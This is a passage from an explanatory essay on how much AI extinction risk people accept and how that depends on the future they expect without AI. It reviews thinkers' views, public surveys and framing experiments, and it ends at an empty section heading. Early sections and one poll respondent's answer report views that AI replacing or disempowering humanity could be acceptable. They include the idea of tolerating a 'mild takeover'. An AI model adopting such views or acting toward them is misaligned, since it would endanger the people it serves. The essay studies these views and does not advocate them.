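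On Sutton's view, how good the world would be without AI hardly affects how much risk is acceptable. Even if humanity could expect a million peaceful years, creating better successors might be worth human extinction. Someone who holds this view could accept a nearly 100% risk of human extinction but only a low risk of a future with no worthwhile minds. A p(doom) that counts only human deaths would not measure what Sutton cares about.

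Hanson combines his view of future AIs as a kind of descendant with his worry about population decline. Aaronson is closer to that view of AIs than you would expect from his low figure of 2%. He wrote that if the future turned out to be a losing war against an alien intelligence, he did not yet know whether he would side with the humans, the alien, both or neither.

Aaronson accepts the risk partly because he expects intelligence and good values to go together to some extent. He argues that education has made people more humane as well as more capable, so an AI that had mastered moral philosophy would be unlikely to keep caring only about some trivial goal. If he is right, AI is less likely to kill everyone, and an AI that did replace humans would be more likely to do something worthwhile afterward. People who expect superintelligence to have arbitrary goals reject both conclusions and think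 an AI that killed everyone would probably be a poor successor to humanity.

### What opponents disagree about

Famous statements are a poor sample of what people think, because the most striking ones get the most attention. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a larger collection, the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which span 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic.

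The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the first point where each pair differed. About 40% of these differences concerned causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Forecasts made up 26%, claims about present facts 19% and values only 11%. For example, Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable and Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, but both treat extinction as unacceptable.

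The most common optimistic arguments were that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, and that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. Both imply that the risk is low, not that a high risk is worth accepting because the alternative is worse. People like Omar may therefore be less typical of AI's defenders than the better-known statements suggest.

The small share of disagreements over values is harder to interpret. The choice between a person-affecting and an impersonal view can move the acceptable risk from 97% to about 1%, more than most forecasts move it. Podcast guests may seldom reach that question because they first disagree about the size of the risk. They also leave many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer about 42% of the value premises from the rest of what the guest said, although human reviewers found few faults in a sample of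 200 arguments.

### Self-interest

Critics suspect that people who profit from AI accept its risks for that reason. When Hubinger made his estimate public, Anthropic was weeks from offering shares to investors at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes the incentives of an engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but that resigning would change nothing. The engineer can earn a very high salary in the meantime, and may share in the power and fame if things go well.

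Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this is the main explanation, since the engineers would die too. They put more weight on optimism and habit. Inventors have often harmed themselves with things they believed were safe. The chemist Thomas Midgley Jr., for example, got lead poisoning from the lead he was promoting. People in AI companies also discuss their p(doom) so often that a number like 20% no longer shocks them. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure in fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect some executives do not really believe the numbers they give.

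Financial interest can also lead people to state a higher risk. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 some executives raised tens of millions of dollars by telling worried donors that AI was a threat to the world. Critics also have financial interests, such as selling books and funding campaigns.

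A motive does not make an argument wrong. Omar's reasoning would be equally good or bad if he held shares in Anthropic.

But motive does affect how far to trust a number that nobody can check. Listeners can test an argument for themselves, but they have to take a developer's word for a private estimate of how the world would fare without advanced AI. An investor who says that civilization is doomed without AI deserves less trust on that point than a forecaster with nothing to gain.

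## Surveys of how much AI risk people accept

Most of the people quoted so far build AI, invest in it or write about it, but everyone else would face the same risk. Pollsters have often asked the public about that risk, usually how likely a disaster is. Few have asked how large a risk people would accept, and there is mostly indirect evidence on how that limit depends on the future they expect without AI.

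### How much risk people say they would accept

In late 2025, a user of an online forum for effective altruists polled its members on the p(doom) at which it becomes unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. The poll listed points to consider, including the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, whether people now alive might gain indefinite lifespans, and the chance that a temporary pause would become permanent. Respondents therefore had information relevant to judging a world without AGI in front of them when they chose a threshold.

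The median acceptable risk was 1%, but only five to seven people gave an answer, so a few more answers could have changed the median substantially. Twelve people estimated the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. If both groups held similar views, the typical respondent thought the risk from building AGI was about fifteen times what they would accept.

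One respondent set the limit at an 80% risk of doom. They thought that even an AGI that took power from humans would probably help them end poverty, factory farming and aging, and that its settling of the universe would have some value. They also feared that a pause before AGI might last until falling birth rates caused the population and economy to collapse, so that nobody ever settled space. Most of the "doom" they were willing to risk was a fairly mild takeover that left people alive. About 80% of the 21 people who defined doom for the poll did not count loss of control as doom, so answers of 80% and 1% may refer to very different events.

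The same respondent still wanted humanity to pause once it had AGI, before going on to superintelligence. By then, they argued, AI would be adding so much risk each year that waiting would be worthwhile despite the other dangers. A permanent pause would also do less harm at that stage, because people could use AGI to create digital copies of human minds, or other conscious beings, that could settle space. A high acceptable-risk threshold is therefore compatible with wanting a pause. (Another forum member objected to the question itself, on the ground that accepting a risk of extinction means accepting a number of expected deaths. A later section takes up that objection.)

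Noetel and colleagues questioned 933 Australians in a much larger survey, the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

This question measures a threshold, and the benefits in it would remove two things people dislike about a world without advanced AI. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, 20 extra years of life justify a 33% risk of killing everyone. Half of the Australians would accept less than a thirtieth of that risk. Their refusal is easier to defend if they care about humanity's survival. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change below 0.1%, so accepting a 1% risk of extinction to remove it would make humanity less safe. Noetel doesn't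 say what reasons people had, or how much risk the other half would accept.

Noetel also reports that 80% of the Australians would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority supported even 50-year delays. The ten-year question does not distinguish Ruth from Omar, because both should support the delay. On Omar's figures, humanity would face a 3.5% risk of some other catastrophe during those ten years, but the AI risk would fall by 4.5 percentage points.

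A 50-year delay would expose humanity to a 16% risk on Omar's figures, so he should reject it if it brought the same reduction in AI risk. On Ord's figures, the risk from waiting would roughly equal that reduction. The majority who would wait 50 years may therefore think that the world is fairly safe without advanced AI, but they may also expect little from AI or not have considered the baseline risk. The published results do not show which of these explanations applies.

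People who cared only about their own lifespans might reject even the ten-year delay. If they expected superintelligence to give them another 1,400 years, their life expectancy under Bostrom's basic timing model would be about 1,330 years with an immediate launch and 1,090 with the delay. Most Australians evidently don't think this way, perhaps because they don't expect such long lives or because they also care about other people.

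### The gap of 4,000 times

SARA's best-known result uses an absolute standard. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. According to Noetel, expert forecasts imply that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as commercial aviation, and AI experts' own forecasts imply that it is 30,000 times as dangerous. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats these figures and dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

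Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come close to reproducing both numbers. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. They gave it a further 1.7% chance of causing a lesser catastrophe. If that catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, it would add about 14 million expected deaths. Over 75 years, the total of 44 million averages about 590,000 expected deaths a year, or 3,900 times as many deaths as in aviation. The same calculation with the experts' forecasts gives about 4.2 million a year, or 28,000 times as many.

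Noetel compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. That comparison averages deaths over possible futures, in most of which AI causes no catastrophe. The forecasts also cover everything AI might do by 2100, whereas people who say AI systems should be as safe as aircraft may be thinking of the products they use now.

The choice of comparison matters even more. An expected 590,000 deaths a year is thousands of times the toll from flying but less than 1% of the 62 million deaths that already occur each year. Someone who hopes AI will cure aging would make the second comparison, and could accept every number in Noetel's calculation and still want to go ahead with AI. The aviation question therefore measures how safe people want AI to be without accounting for the deaths that would occur without it.

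A writer who gives talks on AI around the world asks audiences whether they would press a button that would give everyone a very long, healthy and prosperous life, improve the environment and reduce inequality, but with a 2 to 25% chance of human extinction within five to ten years. A few people vote to press it, most eventually vote against, and a surprising number do not vote. This is only an anecdote, since the writer gives no counts and people can see how their neighbors vote.

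### Why worry about AI does not reveal a threshold

Polls that ask only about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe do not measure how people judge a world without advanced AI or how much AI risk they would accept. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of 3,543 Australians believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. These respondents might want to stop AI, or they might think the risk is worth taking.

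Low political interest in AI doesn't show that people accept its risks. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. These answers don't support the title's claim that such voters don't care, because a voter whose top two issues are rent and medical bills would leave AI off the list even if they objected to the risk.

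Estimates of AI risk can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. In about an hour, their median probability of extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%, although the mean rose by only six percentage points. The audience had chosen to attend, and Kestin and Soares told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They did not ask what probability people would have accepted, so it is unclear whether a persuasive talk also changes how much risk people accept.

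Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% of the audience agreed before the talk. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. Pandemics and nuclear war are dangers from the baseline, but agreeing with the statement only means supporting work against all three risks. Omar could agree with it and still want to build superintelligence to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

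### What people think could end humanity

The public pictures the baseline very differently from Ord or the superforecasters. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents thought of the answers themselves, and the researchers sorted them into categories with a language model and checked the results by hand. The table compares the answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll, in which British people chose up to three causes from a list.

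| Cause of extinction | Named without prompting, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people seem to have chosen only two causes from YouGov's list, which would tend to lower the percentages in the last column. Even so, the percentage for AI was almost twice as high there. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible when they see it on a list, or may be embarrassed to bring it up.

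Climate change was the most common unprompted answer, although Ord considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous. Eric Schmidt's bet that AI will solve climate change may therefore appeal to the public more than an argument based on pandemics.

The survey shows which dangers people think of but not how likely they think those dangers are. Someone who wrote "climate change" might put the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in two. The survey question was also about the world as it is, including AI, so the survey measures only part of the baseline.

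Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely human extinction is this century. The median estimate was 5% among 185 Americans in 2022 and 15% among 143 people in China in 2023, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures include extinction caused by AI. Taken at face value, they would put the public's baseline near Ord's and well below Omar's.

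It would be a mistake to rely heavily on these estimates of extinction risk. Elsey and Moss report that an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans found a median estimate of 15% for extinction from AI alone by 2100, three times what Coleman and colleagues' American respondents gave for all causes together. The surveys used different samples and wording, but the gap is as large as many differences a pollster would want to detect. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and another 16% were unsure.

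### Thresholds that people do not act on

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. An answer of 30% does not mean that the respondent would accept a 30% risk, since people can think a problem deserves a great deal of attention without ranking it first. The median American respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, compared with the 2% they believed it was already spending.

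Answers also depended on whether people were asked about extinction alone or alongside other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. In a later survey, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

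Two experiments tested whether people's priorities follow from the thresholds they state. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This led them to set a stricter limit for extinction risk, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% among the others, but they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of current social problems. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. The training changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities, although their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

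This matters for any poll in which people name an acceptable level of AI risk. Respondents will usually give a number, but it may be only weakly related to whether they would vote for a pause. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons the study didn't measure, such as a stronger concern for those who are suffering now. The SARA questions about delays are more useful because respondents choose between policies.

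### Whether pessimists accept more AI risk

If people reason as Omar does, those who expect the worst from a world without advanced AI should tolerate more risk from building it. But pessimism could also make people want protection from every danger, including AI. There is little evidence about which reaction is more common. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project begun in May 2025 to study public views of extinction, describes the existing scientific literature as scanty.

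The most relevant study is *End of world beliefs are common*, in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from five religious groups and a nonreligious one. They asked when the world would end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would ultimately be good or bad. Nearly a third expected the end within their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, UBC Psychology's account of the study.

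Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as geopolitical risks (including nuclear war) or technological risks (including unregulated AI). They rated how severe the risk was, how much of the harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, while people who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support them.

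These results suggest that people who expect a catastrophe soon are more likely to want to fight the dangers they see than to gamble. But people who thought the end of the world would be good reported a higher tolerance for risk. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they expect a utopia afterward and believe that their own actions matter. Some advocates of superintelligence might fit that description, but their tolerance would come from hope about what follows the upheaval, unlike Omar's, which comes from fear of what happens without it.

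The study was not designed to test his reasoning and has several limits as a test of it. Someone who expects the world to end soon may expect AI to end it, in which case their pessimism isn't about a world without advanced AI. If the groups were of equal size, only about 280 people read about technological risks. They rated how well they could tolerate the harm, without any offer of longer lives or protection from war in return. The researchers measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so they could not show that those beliefs caused the attitudes.

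Other dangers can also make people care less about AI risk without making them want AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a survey analysis from Rethink Priorities, found that many of the Americans who gave reasons for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement argued that other threats were more imminent. Such a person might answer a poll the same way as Omar, worrying about nuclear war and opposing making AI risk a priority. But they think AI is a distraction from the other dangers, while Omar thinks it is the solution to them.

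Surveys that limit the number of answers can also make unrelated opinions look linked. In the British survey, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Elsey and Moss warn that this may be only because these voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left more of their three answers free. For the same reason, someone using those answers to study climate anxiety might wrongly conclude that it makes people less worried about AI.

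### Distrust and doubts about the benefits

The available polls suggest that people who distrust their governments are cautious about AI, even though they might be expected to welcome one that could govern better. According to Noetel, only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Respondents seem to have wanted the government to regulate AI more, despite doubting that it would.

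Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 400 registered American voters with 120 AI researchers. The voters thought harms from AI were more likely and more serious, and were more inclined to slow its development. They were also more wary of letting national governments manage the risk, and more than half of each group preferred international bodies. These differences between groups do not show whether the voters who distrusted their government most were the ones who wanted AI to slow down. The survey had no question about a world without AI, and only about 1.5% of the invited researchers took part.

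Fortune (2025) reports a more direct connection from a poll by the communications firm Edelman in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. In the three richer countries, people tended to embrace AI if they trusted it and reject it if they distrusted it. This is unsurprising, and trust in AI is different from confidence in a future without it.

Another Edelman survey (Edelman, 2026) found that only 32% of people across the countries it covered believed the next generation would be better off, with 21% in the United States and 6% in France. It also found that 54% of people on low incomes expected generative AI to leave them behind. If the same people hold both views, they have a gloomy baseline but no reason to gamble on AI, because they expect others to receive the benefits. The published summary does not show how far the two groups overlap.

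Doubts about AI's benefits may explain much of the public's caution. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 10% of the public and 33% of people who work on AI and language technologies had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found higher shares of optimists, 17% of the public and 56% of experts. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good would refuse almost any risk from it, even if they thought the world would be bleak without it. A low threshold for acceptable risk is therefore poor evidence that people think the world is safe without AI.

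In YouGov's 2023 American poll, 70% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, compared with 69% of those who never used them. One might expect a larger difference if fear of nuclear war drew people toward AI, but using AI tools is a very weak sign that someone would accept a risk of extinction from AI.

### A survey that would measure the link

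To find out whether people's baselines affect the AI risk they accept, researchers would need to ask the same people about both. They could ask respondents to imagine that governments enforce a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, and then to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next century. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an American survey about AI, offers a model for defining such terms. It describes a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. That definition is too broad for extinction but would be useful for a second question about lesser disasters. Researchers should also ask how long people expect to live under the ban, because in several of the models, medical progress affects the threshold more than the risk of war does.

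Respondents would then need a description of what superintelligence would do if it went well, including who would benefit. Many would know little about the subject. In a survey of 2,000 Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, 44% had used AI minimally or not at all. Researchers could then ask respondents for the highest risk of extinction at which they would still build the AI. They could ask this first for a choice between building it now and never building it, and then for a case where waiting ten years would make it safer.

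A question about whether people support AI could not replace this one, because support depends on both how dangerous people think AI is and how much danger they would accept. For example, a general pessimist who put the baseline risk at 30% and the AI risk at 60% would oppose building AI even if they followed the same rule as Omar. A support question would still be a useful addition, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measures support for further AI development on a seven-point scale.

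Researchers could test the rule by asking half of the respondents to suppose that a world without superintelligence faces a 1% risk of extinction this century, and the other half to suppose that it faces a 30% risk, with everything else the same. If people cared only about humanity's survival and followed the simple rule, the first group would accept an AI risk of up to 1% and the second up to 30%. If the two groups gave similar answers, the baseline would matter much less to ordinary people than it does to Omar. Researchers would need to word the question carefully, because people may respond differently to the same risk when it is presented as a way to escape a loss.

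The researchers should also ask whether respondents would vote for a treaty to delay superintelligence, because Coleman and colleagues' participants changed their stated thresholds without changing their priorities. A survey of about 780 people, fewer than SARA had, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1 between people's baselines and their thresholds.

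## Experiments on gambling from a bad starting point

A dangerous world without advanced AI gives Omar a good reason to accept more AI risk than Ruth does. But in many experiments, people who see only losses ahead prefer to gamble, even when the gamble is no better on average than the safe option. If people react to AI in the same way, Omar and others who expect the worst without it may accept more risk than their own estimates support.

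### Why people gamble to avoid losses

According to *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*, such as their present situation. Each additional gain or loss affects them less than the one before. They also feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which psychologists call *loss aversion*.

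Suppose the satisfaction of saving lives grows with the square root of the number saved. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3, or about 8, so the sure option looks better. Now suppose people count deaths instead, and their distress grows with the square root of the number who die. The certain death of 400 people causes distress of 20, while a two-in-three chance that 600 die causes distress of about 16, so the gamble looks better.

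In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked two groups of people to choose between two programs for fighting a hypothetical disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. The first group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the sure option. The second group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

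Later researchers have usually found the same pattern, though weaker. In the largest test, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*). In the dataset from the same survey (Yamada, Ćepulić and colleagues, 2021, *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*), about 66% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and about 64% chose the gamble when they read about deaths.

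Rachev and colleagues found that participants who worried more about the virus were more sensitive to the wording, but no more likely to choose the gamble overall. Their participants also chose the safe option slightly more often than those in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a pre-pandemic project that repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people. A frightening outlook may therefore lead people to accept more AI risk only if they also see the safe option as a loss.

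Not every test has found a clear effect. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025), Gaines reports asking 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to choose a policy for reopening their state, with 600 lives at stake each week. The wording changed the share who chose the sure option by only about five percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the 11 other pandemic tests he reviewed did find a clear effect, so realism alone probably doesn't remove it. Gaines also repeats Kahneman's account of public-health officials who showed the same effect and reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of it. But none of the choices in these studies could save or kill anyone. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals with real money, though the sums in such experiments are tiny compared with the stakes of a decision about superintelligence.

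Another objection is that readers may understand the two descriptions differently, taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In *Exactly*, Joe and Leif (2013) added the word "exactly" to the problem and still found a strong effect. But other researchers found that the effect tends to disappear when the sure option mentions both the people who live and the people who die. Anyone surveying the public about AI risk could use that version.

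### One AI gamble in two descriptions

Suppose a plague will kill all eight billion people unless humanity acts. Ordinary defenses would certainly save two billion. A superintelligence has a 25% chance of stopping the plague completely and a 75% chance of failing, in which case everyone dies.

An opponent of AI could say that two billion people will be saved without AI, and that with it there is a 25% chance of saving eight billion and a 75% chance of saving nobody. An advocate could say that six billion people will die without AI, and that with it there is a 25% chance that nobody will die and a 75% chance that eight billion will. Both descriptions are accurate, and the expected number of deaths is six billion with or without AI.

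Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths should accept an AI risk of up to 75%. Under the square-root assumption, a person thinking in terms of lives saved would accept at most 50%, while one thinking in terms of deaths would accept up to 87%. At 87%, the gamble would lead to about 900 million more expected deaths than ordinary defenses would. A bad baseline can justify accepting a high risk, but in this example the feeling of loss raises the threshold 12 percentage points above what the odds justify.

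On an impersonal view, the wording shouldn't matter. Two billion survivors could rebuild civilization, so humanity is certain to survive without AI, and the simple rule allows no AI risk.

The example uses a very high risk because the original experiment did. According to prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance against unlikely disasters. At a 10% risk of extinction, this tendency could cancel the temptation to gamble. The disease experiment is therefore better evidence about gambles with a very high risk than about the risks that most AI researchers estimate.

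People's reference points also matter when they think about their own deaths. Someone who takes a normal lifespan for granted sees another 1,400 years as a gain and an early death from AI as a loss, so loss aversion should make them refuse the gamble. Someone who sees dying at 80 as an avoidable loss should be more willing to gamble. Bostrom's remark that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence encourages people to see a normal death as an avoidable loss, while the Australian survey question about 20 extra years of life encouraged them to take a normal lifespan for granted.

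These experiments can show that wording changes people's choices, but not which reference point people should use. Gaines points out that risk aversion is "a taste, not an error". The same is true of a preference for gambling if a person keeps it however the choice is worded.

### When people prefer to leave things as they are

Loss aversion can also make people too cautious. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave some participants several options on equal terms and told others that one was already in place. In one task about investing an inheritance, participants were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it. University faculty also tended to stay with their existing health and retirement plans. According to *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006), the usual explanation is that people feel the loss of the existing option more strongly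 than the gain from the alternative.

In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the original scenarios in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in three of them. (A later section discusses the reversal test, which is meant to detect this bias.)

Whether people gamble should depend on whether they think their present situation can last. In the disease problem it can't, because people will die under either program, whereas the investor can leave the money alone. Ruth thinks humanity can go on much as it does now, so she should see AI's dangers as losses and give them more weight than its benefits. Omar thinks the present is likely to end in disaster, so he should be more tempted to gamble. Prospect theory therefore predicts that they will disagree about AI more than their estimates require.

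What people regard as doing nothing also matters. For someone who pictures a world without superintelligence, doing nothing means not building superintelligence. But companies are already developing more powerful AI every year, and someone who sees that as normal may think of a pause as the risky change.

In *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) tested whether preselecting an option changes how often people gamble. The 960 participants, most of them students, chose between a sure option and a gamble in the disease problem and in a financial crisis scenario. They gambled 45% of the time when no option was preselected, 57% when the gamble was preselected, and 44% when the sure option was preselected.

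If this result carries over to AI, a public that sees AI development as the default will accept more risk, but making a pause the default may do little to make people more cautious. However, about half of the participants given a preselected option thought that someone had chosen it by calculation, and the effect was strongest among them, so they may have been following what they took to be good advice. People might similarly assume that a company or government would go ahead with AI only if an expert had found the risk acceptable.

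### Whether extinction seems worse than its death toll

In the plague example, the acceptable risk falls from 75% to zero if losing humanity's future is much worse than losing the people now alive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people consider it much worse, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

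The researchers took the second answer to mean that a person finds extinction uniquely bad. They gave other groups different versions of the scenario. One version replaced people with zebras, another made people unable to have children instead of killing them, and a third reminded participants of the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it avoided extinction. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

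| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

A participant could think that extinction is far worse than its death toll alone and still answer that the first difference is greater. In a world of eight billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts deaths equally would find the second difference greater only if they thought losing the future was worse than another 4.8 billion deaths.

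The reminder doubled the share in both countries, so many people probably hadn't thought about the distant future until the researchers mentioned it. In a 2022 survey of Americans, Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The most popular included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

The promise of utopia had an even larger effect. Some of the increase may have come from a more vivid description of extinction, since the utopia version also said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if everyone died.

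Advocates of AI also promise a wonderful future, which can make a gamble on AI look better or worse depending on whether humanity could reach that future without it. In the experiment, humanity reaches utopia as long as it survives, even after a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. If humanity can reach utopia without AI, the promise is a reason to protect its survival, and the simple rule applies. With a 10% chance of extinction without AI, the highest acceptable AI risk is then 10%. If only AI can bring about utopia, and utopia is ten times as valuable as the future without it, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%. The researchers did not test a utopia that people could reach only by taking a risk.

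These experiments also did not test a bleak future. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a worse future considered extinction less bad, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. People who expect a bad future without advanced AI may therefore accept more AI risk because they think there is less to lose. Unlike a reaction to wording, this could be consistent reasoning if they are right about the future.

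### Bleak outlooks and risky technology

A developer that is losing a race also starts from a bad position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game in which each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A player who chose unsafe development moved forward 1.5 steps instead of one and immediately earned more, but was more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

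Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis and had weak statistical support. Unsafe development was also the fastest way to catch up, which is a simpler explanation than prospect theory. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer's gamble could endanger everyone.

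*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who considered AI riskier gave more support to military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fear of rivals may also help explain this result. The researchers suggest that danger can make a technology seem necessary, or that people who call AI risky may only mean that it is important. The survey could not establish which explanation was right, or whether fear caused the support.

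People's acceptance of a catastrophe is also related to what they believe comes after it. PsyPost reports on five studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. In the survey of apocalyptic beliefs, according to Petrova, the risk-tolerant Americans who thought the end would be good were also more supportive of extreme measures against global threats, which puzzled the researchers. This suggests that someone can tolerate a danger and still want to prevent it, so these studies are poor evidence of a willingness to gamble on AI.

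Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a closer parallel to AI. It is risky, and people consider it mainly because they expect dangerous warming without it. *A new hope or phantom menace* (2025), a study of climate emotions, suggests that such technologies may give people hope, or at least help them avoid despair. If so, a bleak climate forecast would give people a reason to support them.

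Experiments on solar geoengineering have mostly varied the description of the technology, not how bad the climate would be without it. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* reports that negative information could affect support for a research program more than equally strong positive information. This fits loss aversion and suggests that warnings about AI may influence people more than promises of its benefits.

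*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters. Their support for geoengineering depended much more on whether the information came from their own party than on how the message presented it. If AI becomes as partisan as climate policy, voters may care more about which party a forecast comes from than about how bleak it is.

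## Whether the comparison is coherent

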